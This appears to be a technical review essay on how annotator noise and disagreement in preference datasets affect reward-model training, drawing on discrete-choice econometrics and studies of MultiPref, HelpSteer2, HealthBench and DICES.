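Joffre Swait and Wiktor Adamowicz (2001) made the noise depend on the difficulty of the choice. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) cite them for the idea of using *entropy*, which reflects how similar the options are. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the options, where p is an option's predicted probability. A choice between two equally attractive options has an entropy of 0.69, while one with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.20. Other researchers have measured difficulty by counting the options or the attributes on which they differ. Fiebig and colleagues add that some attributes, such as those of high-tech goods, may be intrinsically hard to evaluate, and that people differ in their ability to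 handle complexity.

Many of these measures have obvious counterparts for prompts, such as the length of the responses or the number of claims an annotator has to check. Entropy is a more awkward choice, because it depends on the same difference in value that the analyst is trying to estimate. If annotators are noisier whenever two responses are close in quality, that changes the shape of the curve linking reward gaps to votes, but it doesn't mean that one prompt is noisier than another.

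### How well variance equations work

By the 2000s, variance equations had become a standard option in statistical software, but few people had checked how well they perform. Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, tested them on simulated data, where the true weights were known. They created 1,000 datasets of 1,000 choices each. Two features determined the choices, with weights of 2 and 3, and two others determined the noise, with weights of 1 and 2. All four were independent and normally distributed, which should have made estimation easy.

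Even with exactly the right model, the confidence intervals were too narrow. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of datasets, but the intervals for the four weights did so in only 82–86%. For ordinary probit on data with equal noise, the figures were 92% and 95%. The variance equation did much better when answers fell into four ordered categories instead of two, with intervals that contained the true value in 95–99% of datasets. Ordered answers give some indication of how strongly a person leans, unlike a yes or no.

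The estimates got much worse when Keele and Park deliberately misspecified the model, either by leaving out a feature or by replacing it with a strongly correlated stand-in.

| Model that the analyst fits | Shrinkage of the choice weights, yes-or-no answers | Shrinkage of the choice weights, four ordered answers |
|---|---|---|
| No variance equation | 50% | 48% |
| Stand-in for a noise feature, correlation 0.90 | 36% | 33% |
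| Stand-in for a noise feature, correlation 0.70 | 56% | 54% |
| One noise feature missing | 65–66% | about 65% |
| Stand-in for a choice feature, correlation 0.90 | 61–65% | 61–65% |

Modeling the variance helps if the equation is nearly correct, but a mediocre equation does more harm than ignoring the noise. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because the same stand-in shrank the weights by only 8% and 19% in an ordinary probit. Having ordered answers hardly helped with any of these mistakes.

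Keele and Park's design was extreme, though. The logarithm of the noise scale had a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a case one standard deviation above the average was nearly 90 times as noisy as one a standard deviation below it. Noise may well vary far less between prompts, and the resulting biases may be far smaller too. In the first four rows, whenever the model included both choice weights, they shrank by almost the same percentage, so their ratio barely changed. This fits Ginker and Lieberman's argument, since the noise in these simulations was unrelated to the choice features.

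The weights in the variance equation were also wrong, and they matter more to anyone who wants to correct for noisy prompts. With the better stand-in for a noise feature, they came out 19% and 28% too small. One extra unit of the stronger noise feature multiplied the noise by 7.4, but a weight 28% too small implies a factor of only 4.2, so a correction based on it would leave much of the distortion in place.

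Keele and Park also re-estimated the margins of error for the abortion data by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many random resamples of the respondents. The measure of conflicting values was now significant for three of the seven questions instead of five. They advise using a variance equation when the noise differs between well-defined groups, and otherwise fitting an ordinary probit and accepting the bias.

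Even with better margins of error, the equation would still have two possible interpretations. Keele and Park repeat the political scientist Christopher Achen's argument that the formula Φ(xβ / exp(zγ)) also describes people who are all equally noisy but whose leanings are weaker when z is high. A respondent torn between two values may have a strong leaning that wavers a lot or a weak leaning that wavers a little. Both descriptions give the same probability for every answer, so an analyst cannot tell them apart with any dataset. An analyst who calls exp(zγ) noise is assuming that z does not affect the leaning.

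That assumption can still be reasonable. If a feature shrinks ten unrelated weights by exactly the same factor, extra noise is a simpler explanation than ten separate changes of taste that happen to match. But simplicity doesn't prove it, because someone who cares less about the whole decision would produce the same pattern.

### The dispute over random scale

Often nobody has measured what makes some people noisier than others. Fiebig and colleagues tried to estimate differences in noise anyway, by treating each person's scale as a random draw. Economists usually write the scale as a number λ that multiplies the weights, so a large λ means little noise. In one version of their *generalized multinomial logit* model, person n has the weights

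λ_n × (β + η_n)

where β is the population average and η_n contains the person's own deviations from it. An additional parameter controls how far λ_n also multiplies the deviations. The standard alternative, called mixed logit, has the deviations but no λ_n, and usually assumes that they follow a normal distribution.

Fiebig and colleagues compared the models on ten datasets, in which people chose among medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays or charge cards. A model with random scale scored best on every dataset under two statistical criteria that penalize extra parameters. The best model was the generalized one in seven datasets and a simpler one, in which people differ only in scale, in the other three. Scale seemed to matter more for medical decisions and phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards, so the researchers tentatively suggested that noise varies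 more when the options are complex.

They also tested the method on 20 artificial datasets, generated from a model fitted to women's decisions about cervical screening. The parameter that governs how much the scale varies had a true value of 0.890, and the average estimate was 0.891. So the method can recover differences in scale, at least when the analyst assumes the right shape for the distribution of tastes.

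Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that this condition makes it futile to try to separate differences in scale from differences in weights. The choices depend only on the product of the scale λ and the weights. A mixed logit with correlated weights already allows for differences in scale, because a more consistent person has larger weights on everything. Multiplying the weights by a random λ gives the distribution of the products a more flexible shape, and a better fit may reflect only that added flexibility.

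Their evidence comes from 17,020 choices by 2,197 Danish travellers between a faster route and a cheaper one. With normally distributed weights, adding a random scale raised the log-likelihood by 307 points for one extra parameter. Most analysts would take that as overwhelming evidence that the noise differs. Hess and Rose then gave the weights a lognormal distribution, which also rules out travellers who enjoy paying more. A lognormal scale times lognormal weights is again lognormal, so a random scale cannot add flexibility here. The gain fell to less than 3 points, and the estimated variation in scale was not significantly different from zero.

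The two sides are closer than they first appear. Fiebig and colleagues describe random scale and random weights as two ways of specifying how weights vary, and call it a common misconception that they are fundamentally different. Their ten datasets show that normal distributions describe people's weights poorly, but can't show how much of the remaining variation is noise. Hess and Rose have the better argument on that point.

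Hess and Rose exempt models in which the scale depends on something the analyst has measured, and they say the work of Swait and Louviere and of Swait and Adamowicz is unaffected. They also think separation should be possible when the scale helps explain a second measurement besides the choices, or when the utility formula is nonlinear in the weights. But they warn that a measured feature may reflect differences in taste that the model omits. Achen's argument explains this warning, because an analyst can see from the data that choices vary with a feature, but the claim that the feature changes only the noise has to come from outside the data.

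### From travellers to prompts

Engineers can borrow the variance equation more safely than the random scale. They can measure a prompt's topic or the length of its responses and let the noise depend on these features. Preference datasets with tens of thousands of pairs should also reduce the problem Keele and Park found in samples of 1,000, where the margins of error were too narrow. More data would not help if the features were poor proxies for what makes annotators disagree.

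Economists can use money to remove the noise scale from their estimates. To find out how much people would pay to save an hour, a transport planner divides the weight on time by the weight on cost, and the noise scale cancels. Policy training uses the reward gap itself, divided by the same β on every prompt, so the noise scale remains. Engineers also have no equivalent of money, because no feature of responses has the same value on every prompt. Even the value of factual accuracy varies, since a mistake about a drug dose matters more than a mistake about a film's release date. A smaller weight on accuracy for film prompts could mean either that annotators are noisier there or that they rightly think less is at stake.

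Economists also observe each person many times. The Danish travellers made up to eight choices each, and the women in the screening data made 32. Fiebig and colleagues cite earlier work showing that with a single choice per person, very different amounts of variation fit the data almost equally well. Engineers who want to treat a prompt's noise scale as a random draw face the same problem when the prompt has only one pair and one vote. Annotators are more like the economists' respondents because each usually judges many pairs. An engineer could use similar models to study which annotators are noisier, although Hess and Rose's objection would apply there too.

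A reward model is also far more flexible than the models in this literature. An economist's model may have five or ten weights that apply to everyone, so proportional shrinkage is easy to recognize. A large neural network can learn a different weight for accuracy on every kind of prompt, so it can reproduce any pattern of noise as a pattern of values. Adding a second output for the noise scale can separate noise from values only if the engineer also restricts the reward, for example by requiring that some qualities count equally on different kinds of prompts. Preference data alone can't show whether that restriction is true.

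## Where annotators disagree, and how much

Researchers can see disagreement only when several people judge the same pair of responses, and few public datasets record such votes. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare groups of annotators but had to drop two of four candidate datasets. In one, only one participant had rated each conversation. The other was HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset whose main release contains only combined scores. Zhang and colleagues had earlier worked with the makers of HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, to publish the individual judgments behind both.

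### Everyday prompts

Most prompts in the two datasets come from real conversations with chatbots. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. *ResponseRank* reports that two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each pair. Each annotator either called a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so Zhang and colleagues had to infer preferences from the scores, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

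Preferences are *diverging* when annotators chose different winners and at least one of them held more than a slight preference. This was true of about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators held significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalizes annotators much more for strong preferences in opposite directions than for neighbouring answers. Kappa was low for both MultiPref (0.268) and HelpSteer2 (0.389).

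The share of diverging pairs depends on the size of the panel as well as on the prompts. If every pair in a dataset had a win rate of 88%, like the clearest of the three prompts in the earlier example, panels of four would still split 40% of the time and panels of three 32%. A divergence rate of 39% therefore shows that disagreement is common, but researchers have to compare different kinds of prompt to show that some are noisier than others.

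### What the annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read diverging pairs from both datasets and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. Four of these concern refusals. Two describe why a model refused, and the other two describe the kinds of responses annotators were comparing.

| Category | What is in dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt is right | 20% | 22% |
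| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal, safety | Whether the request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal, capabilities | Whether the model could have tried | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One response helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
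| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response is wrong, and how much that matters | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. Annotators as a group tend to favour longer responses, but individuals often disagree about how long a response should be. The two datasets differ most on refusals. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection meant to provoke harmful answers, so its annotators often had to choose between two refusals. This never came up in the HelpSteer2 sample.

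Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Style, complexity or an underspecified prompt played a part in over 75% of the disagreements they examined. If they are right, the usual practice of treating a minority vote as noise is wrong for most contested pairs.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each to check that they agreed. With samples this small, the 38% for verbosity has a margin of error of 10 to 13 percentage points. The coders' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for choosing exactly the same set of causes.

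A larger problem is that the taxonomy has no category for annotator carelessness. Its "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, such as the Sieve of Eratosthenes answer. The coders had no way to detect an annotator who skimmed both responses and clicked the wrong one. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a coder can usually find a sensible reason for a disagreement, even if it didn't affect anyone's vote. The study shows that most disagreements could reflect taste or interpretation, but not how many annotators would have made the same choice the next day.

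### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref assumed that annotators within each of its two groups would not vary. Jha checked this and found that the two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time, counting answers as different even if one expert called a tie and the other did not.

Jha compared the groups only on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. The results were similar for MT-Bench, an older benchmark whose creators and recruited experts judged 246 comparable items. Those two groups gave different answers on 30.5% of the items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

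Jha regards 9.2% as a lower limit, since the excluded pairs are the harder ones. But some reversals would happen even if expertise made no difference. If there were no ties and all four annotators were interchangeable, each picking the better response 82% of the time, the two groups would still name opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where both were unanimous. Splitting the same four people into two random pairs would show how many reversals come from chance, and only any excess would count as an effect of expertise.

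HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, gives better evidence on prompts that require a lot of expertise. Physicians judged whether an AI model's response to each conversation met a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 response-criterion pairs, nearly all judged by two physicians each, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5%.

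Physicians had separately tagged some of the prompts by what made them uncertain. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, 13.4% where the only uncertainty came from unsettled medical science, and 13.2% where there was neither kind of uncertainty. Since the graders had the same task throughout, this is good evidence that disagreement depends on the prompt. It also suggests that experts disagree because information is missing, not because the medicine is difficult. Similarly, physicians in *ClinConsensus (2026)*, a Chinese medical benchmark, often disagreed about plausible responses that left details such as medication limits or emergency thresholds implicit.

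However, the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas could explain little of the rest. None of the 300 possible comparisons between 26 medical specialties showed a significant difference. A model that used simple features such as word counts to predict which cases graders would disagree on scored 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that used a numerical summary of the full text scored just below 0.5.

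If nothing in the text indicates which cases will divide physicians, a reward model can't fit that noise, and the predicted shrinkage would be weak. But the predictors were simple, and two votes are a poor measure of how contested a case is. A large network trained on the votes themselves might predict disagreement better.

Mental health seems to be much more contested. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented users on eight qualities, using shared instructions. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm and highest on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder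 (ADHD), even though safety rules are clearer for suicide.

In interviews, each psychiatrist described a consistent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the ratings would produce a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgment.

Part of this disagreement would disappear in a preference dataset. Some psychiatrists were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A psychiatrist who scores every response 1.69 points lower than a colleague can still rank every pair of responses in the same order. The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists would also disagree about some rankings, but we can't tell how many from the low correlations.

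No study here asked the same people the same question about both specialist and everyday prompts. The evidence that ambiguity increases disagreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that a need for expertise increases it.

### Contested safety prompts

Four votes per pair are too few to distinguish a 60% majority from a 90% one. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*, has enough votes to measure the split. Its more thorough part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. All 123 raters, chosen for a balance of ages and ethnic groups in the United States, judged every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 votes per conversation are enough to estimate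 the share who find it unsafe to within about 10 percentage points, whereas five votes would leave a margin of more than 40 points.

About a third of all ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe". A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five colleagues checked the label. The final label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of conversations. With 104 raters, chance can explain few of those differences, and hiring more people from the same crowd wouldn't remove the rest.

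The expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe in 30% of cases, while the reverse happened in 4%. This suggests that the experts had a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe, rather than a different ranking of the conversations. As with the harsher psychiatrists, the disagreement could be smaller if annotators chose between two responses instead.

Google researchers later built a similar dataset for images, called DIVE (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Whose View of Safety?*). They collected harm ratings from 637 people, with 20 to 30 ratings for each of 1,000 images and the prompt that produced it. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the researchers had picked images that divided earlier raters, starting with those on which six previous labels had split three to three, so the figure applies only to contested images.

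DIVE also shows how much of the disagreement raters' backgrounds explain. If a woman and a man rated images independently, the woman would give the higher harm score with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. Between Black and White raters the figure was 0.57, the largest difference between ethnic groups. These effects are real, but most of the disagreement must lie within the groups, so an engineer who knew every annotator's age, gender and ethnicity still couldn't predict most of the split votes.

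### How filtering hides disagreement

Engineers who download a preference dataset may see little of this disagreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) describes how Nvidia collected direct comparisons of responses to the HelpSteer2 prompts. For each prompt, three to five annotators chose the better of two responses and rated it slightly better, better or much better, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Agreement among the raw answers, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489.

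The team then kept the three most similar answers for each pair. If the annotators answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the team would drop the −3. They also removed the 10% of pairs whose remaining answers were still more than two points apart, as in this example, and kappa rose to 0.843. Finally, they removed the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878.

Wang and colleagues filtered the data to get clean labels, and a reward model trained on the result topped a leading benchmark. But the kappa of 0.878 measures how well the filter worked, not how much people agree. The 6,766 pairs in the final training set also give a reward model little evidence of which prompts divide people, because the filter removed the pairs that would have provided it.

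Filtering may also explain a result from HelpSteer3, Nvidia's larger successor, which has more than 36,000 training pairs with a winner. Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong preferences are easier to reproduce than weak ones. They set aside one annotator's vote on a pair and kept the case only if all the others had chosen the same winner. They then averaged the others' preference strength and checked whether the set-aside vote agreed with them.

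| Average strength of the other annotators' preference | Votes checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference of 3.65 percentage points between weak and strong preferences has a 95% interval of roughly 3.0 to 4.3, and the researchers found a similar difference in a part of the data eight times as large. They conclude that preference strength is evidence of how reliable a vote is. They also warn that the 100% rates do not mean annotators always agree, since the count excludes any case in which the others disagreed.

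The perfect scores may be a product of filtering. Suppose two of three annotators prefer A with an average strength above 1. At least one of them must have answered 2 or 3 in A's favour, so a third annotator who preferred B, even slightly, would be at least three points away, and the HelpSteer2 filter would remove the pair. A vote for B can survive only alongside two slight preferences for A. If Nvidia prepared HelpSteer3 in the same way, all remaining pairs above the lowest band would show full agreement, whatever the annotators thought. The absence of any dissenting vote among 3,929 fits this explanation well. To test the link between strength and agreement properly, researchers would need the votes from before any filtering.

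### Telling the causes apart

A 62% vote for A can come from a small difference in quality (as with the birthday greetings), careless judgment of a large difference (as with the medical answers), or opposed tastes. Researchers can't use agreement rates to distinguish these causes, but some study designs make it possible.

The most direct is to ask the same person twice. Let p_i be the probability that annotator i chooses A, and suppose that the second answer does not depend on the memory of the first. Two different annotators disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the average of the p_i. One annotator contradicts an earlier answer with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). Averaging the second quantity over all annotators and subtracting it from the first leaves

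disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 × variance of p_i

Two annotators disagree 47% of the time if everyone chooses A with probability 0.62, and also if 62% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B. In the first case, one annotator asked twice also gives different answers 47% of the time, while in the second, annotators never contradict themselves. The rate at which two annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator gives different answers, measures how much of the disagreement is stable.

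Borgohain and Mariathas could not do this, because no HealthBench physician graded the same case twice. They cite research on breast biopsies that suggests what such a test might find. Pathologists agreed with each other on only 48% of borderline cases, known as atypia, but pathologists who reviewed the same atypia slide twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. These figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from individual experts being inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens found inconsistency in about a quarter of answers on language tasks, which is also too much to ignore.

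Repeat ratings can show that two annotators consistently disagree, but not why. They may have different tastes or read the prompt differently, or one of them may lack some knowledge. Adding the missing context to an ambiguous prompt and collecting new votes would test whether differing interpretations caused the disagreement. The HealthBench tags suggest that adding context would reduce disagreement, but HealthBench did not rewrite the prompts to test this.

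*Adjudication* suits disagreements caused by missing knowledge. Experts examine the disputed pair, compare their arguments and try to settle it. This works best when there is a fact to find, as in the number theory example. If informed people still disagree after hearing each other out, the dispute is probably about values. An expert's verdict alone may not show which kind of dispute it is. When an expert in the DICES data chooses "unsafe" against the crowd's majority, the expert may know more about the risks or have a stricter view of what is acceptable.

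Researchers can also ask annotators for their reasons. Nvidia's annotators had to justify each preference in writing, and the interviews with the psychiatrists revealed approaches that no analysis of ratings could have identified. But Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may invent a reason afterwards. Written reasons also take time and are hard to compare.

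Their alternative is to infer each annotator's rules from many labels. They list 483 concepts that may appear in a text, such as ammunition, and fit a simple model for each person that predicts "unsafe" from the concepts present. Comparing these models can show that one annotator was judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply and needs better training, or that two groups weigh the same content differently. Aroyo and colleagues had left separating sincere beliefs from rater error in DICES to future work, and the researchers applied this method to that dataset. They admit that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague safety rule always means favouring somebody's values.

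None of these designs separates a small difference in quality from a noisy judgment. Someone choosing between two nearly equal responses can contradict themselves as often as someone who carelessly reads two very different ones. Small differences cause some of the disagreement. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation (2026)* reports that experts agreed much more when they compared three systems of clearly different quality than when they compared six, several of them similar. In MultiPref, however, Jha found that the two groups of annotators differed about equally often whether the models behind the responses were close or far apart in quality. A stronger model doesn't give the better response to every prompt, so the difference in two models' average quality may be a poor guide to the difference between any one pair of responses.

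An annotator may call a response "much better" because the difference is large or because it is easy to see, so preference strength doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't distinguish a larger reward gap from one that is only larger relative to the noise.

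## Do trained reward models show the predicted shrinkage?

If a network can recognize which prompts divide annotators, it should learn smaller reward gaps on them. Two groups have measured reward gaps in trained models, and their results initially seem to conflict.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on at least 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every annotator's vote as a separate example. They defined a model's confidence on a test pair as the Bradley–Terry probability that the response with the higher reward is preferred. A confidence of 0.67 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.7, and 0.79 to about 1.3.

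| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
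| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, their confidence was three or four points lower on diverging pairs. In all four columns, pairs with strong preferences on both sides got larger reward gaps than diverging pairs in general. The models gave their smallest gaps to pairs that most annotators called a tie, so they could often recognize responses of similar quality, but they were much worse at recognizing responses that people disagree about.

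Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small reward gap could signal that a pair is contested. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their own single-reward models scored between 0.438 and 0.489. Two large public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. With so few contested test pairs, the standard error is about 0.04, so only Nemotron's score is clearly different from chance, and Nemotron tended to give contested pairs larger gaps.

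Fang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3.2-3B and got smaller gaps with soft labels than with majority labels, which they take as confirmation of the predicted shrinkage.

### Smaller gaps overall

Soft labels would shrink the gaps even if the network couldn't tell which pairs were contested. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HelpSteer2 an average of 74% of annotators chose the majority's response. A network that always picked the majority's winner but couldn't tell contested pairs from agreed ones would minimize its loss on soft labels by predicting 74% for every pair, which is a gap of 1.0. If it were trained on majority labels instead, it would keep raising the gap until something else stopped it. The gaps would therefore be much smaller with soft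 labels, but a unanimous pair would still get the same gap as one that split the annotators three to two.

*Label smoothing* would have the same effect without measuring disagreement, because it replaces every hard label with the same fixed number below 1, such as 0.74. If soft labels teach a network where people disagree, they should beat label smoothing. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that earlier studies of soft-label training lack this comparison. Fang and colleagues don't make it either, and they discarded evenly split pairs, which are the best examples for teaching a network to give a gap of zero.

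Zhang and colleagues' results show the same overall shrinkage. Training on all votes instead of majority labels lowered the average confidence from 0.762 to 0.647 on MultiPref and from 0.725 to 0.688 on HelpSteer2. The drop was only slightly larger on diverging pairs than on agreed ones (13.5 points against 11.7 on MultiPref, and 4.4 against 3.3 on HelpSteer2). Fang and colleagues measured only the average shrinkage, so the two experiments can't be compared on this difference.

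For the models trained on all votes, average confidence was close to the rate at which the model's preferred response matched an individual annotator's choice. On MultiPref, confidence was 64.7% and the match rate was 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, they were 68.8% and 67.8%. The models trained on majority labels were overconfident, with an average confidence of 76.2% against a match rate of 66.3% on MultiPref, and 72.5% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2.

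People usually call such a match good calibration, but a calibrated model can still be too confident on some comparisons and not confident enough on others. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) explains that calibration constrains only the average error among comparisons with the same predicted probability. A reward model that predicts the pooled 75% for both the clearest and the noisiest prompts in the earlier example is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though its reward gap is too small for the votes on the clear prompts and too large for the votes on the noisy ones.

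The calibration scores that Fang and colleagues report have the same limit, because a model can improve its score by being less confident on every prompt. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, their 3B model trained on MultiPref scored 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. Majority labels made it so overconfident that it did worse than a constant 50%. An 8B model trained on HelpSteer2 showed the reverse, scoring 0.248 with soft labels and 0.235 with majority labels. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, whose labels mark the correct answer among four responses to each prompt. Those labels contain no split votes, so they can't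 show whether confidence falls where people disagree.

### How much the agreement test could have found

Four votes sort pairs only roughly into agreed and contested. Suppose half of all pairs are clear, with a true vote share of 88%, and the other half are noisy, with a true vote share of 62%. A panel of four would be unanimous on 60% of the clear pairs and 17% of the noisy ones. Clear pairs would then make up 78% of the unanimous group and 32% of the split group. Even a reward model whose confidence matched every true vote share would average 82% confidence on the unanimous pairs and 71% on the split ones, and its AUROC for separating the two groups would be 0.73 instead of 1.

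The trained models scored far below that, but the best possible score is also lower if real prompts differ less than these invented ones. The samples were also small. On MultiPref, the difference in confidence between agreed and diverging pairs has a margin of error of about plus or minus three points, so the flat result is consistent with modest shrinkage.

Smaller differences in quality could also explain the lower confidence on HelpSteer2's diverging pairs, so it is not clear evidence of absorbed noise. Annotators tend to agree when one response is much better, and a larger difference in quality raises the reward gap even if the noise is the same everywhere. The MultiPref result is more surprising for this reason, because smaller differences in quality and greater noise should both have lowered the model's confidence on diverging pairs, but it hardly changed.

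A lack of clues in the text about which pairs will divide people can't be the whole explanation, because models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a spread of opinions scored up to 0.65 on the same test. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also reports predictions for HelpSteer2 that match the distribution of human ratings better than one global distribution applied to every response. Networks can therefore learn some of the disagreement, but the reward gaps of ordinary models barely reflect it.

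### Do the labels hide the disagreement?

On MultiPref, replacing majority labels with the individual votes barely separated contested pairs from agreed ones. The difference in confidence went from 1.2 points in the wrong direction to 0.6 points in the right one. This suggests that majority labels are not the main problem here. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a network can output a spread of probabilities and loses track of human disagreement only because engineers train it on a single winner.

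Majority labels still carry some information about how annotators split. In the earlier example, majority labels from panels of three shrank the gaps on noisier prompts in almost the same proportion as individual votes did. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) gives some support from a different task, rating the severity of cyberbullying comments. Classifiers that had never seen the split votes recovered most of the label distribution after a correction to their output probabilities, and training on the distributions improved the results only slightly. But the correction requires some comments with several labels each, and rating one comment is simpler than comparing two long answers.

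Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so there are no votes to average within a pair. This may not matter if the network pools votes across similar pairs, but it does if the network memorizes individual pairs. In that case, a single vote pushes the reward gap up without limit, while a gap of 1.1 best fits a pair that split three to one. Extra votes per pair should therefore help most when training is long and the network has few similar pairs to learn from.

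In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a popular reward model trained on existing datasets of binary choices, which usually have one annotator per pair. For 150 pairs of responses, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. On the 44 prompts with a single correct answer, the model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with these estimates, with an average error of 16 percentage points. On the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation was 0.57 and the average error was 26 points.

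Shares that all lie near 50% on contested prompts can by themselves lower a correlation, but they would not make the average error larger. Too much shrinkage is unlikely to have caused such errors, because a prediction of 50% would have been less than 26 points off on any prompt where between 24% and 76% of people prefer the first response. The model was probably too decisive on many of these prompts, or favoured the wrong response.

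Padmakumar and colleagues then used Llama-3-70B to generate ten artificial votes on each training pair. They changed the loss to require a larger gap for pairs with unanimous votes than for pairs with divided votes. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation rose to 0.63 and the average error fell to 23 points. Information about which pairs are contested seems to help a model trained on single votes, although the improvement is small and is based on the guesses of three people.

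Scarce labels can't explain the flat result on MultiPref, where the model trained on four votes per pair, but four votes are still a poor measure of a split. Halpern and colleagues prove that a panel of n annotators adds an unavoidable error of p(1 − p)/n to any comparison between predictions and votes, where p is the true share. With four annotators and a true share of 62%, this is 0.059, nearly as much as the squared error of 0.0625 from treating a 75–25 split as unanimous. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* notes that several studies of soft labels never varied the number of annotators, so there is little evidence on how many votes a network needs.

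### Overfitting and shared style preferences

Overfitting inflates gaps because a network that has memorized its training pairs can lower the loss further only by becoming more certain. Its confidence on held-out pairs should then exceed its accuracy, and the excess should grow with training. The majority-label models are overconfident in this way, but majority labels would cause some overconfidence even without memorization. The models trained on all votes don't show it, since their average confidence nearly equals their accuracy. Overfitting could explain their flat pattern only if it inflated the gaps on contested pairs and deflated those on agreed pairs by about the same amount.

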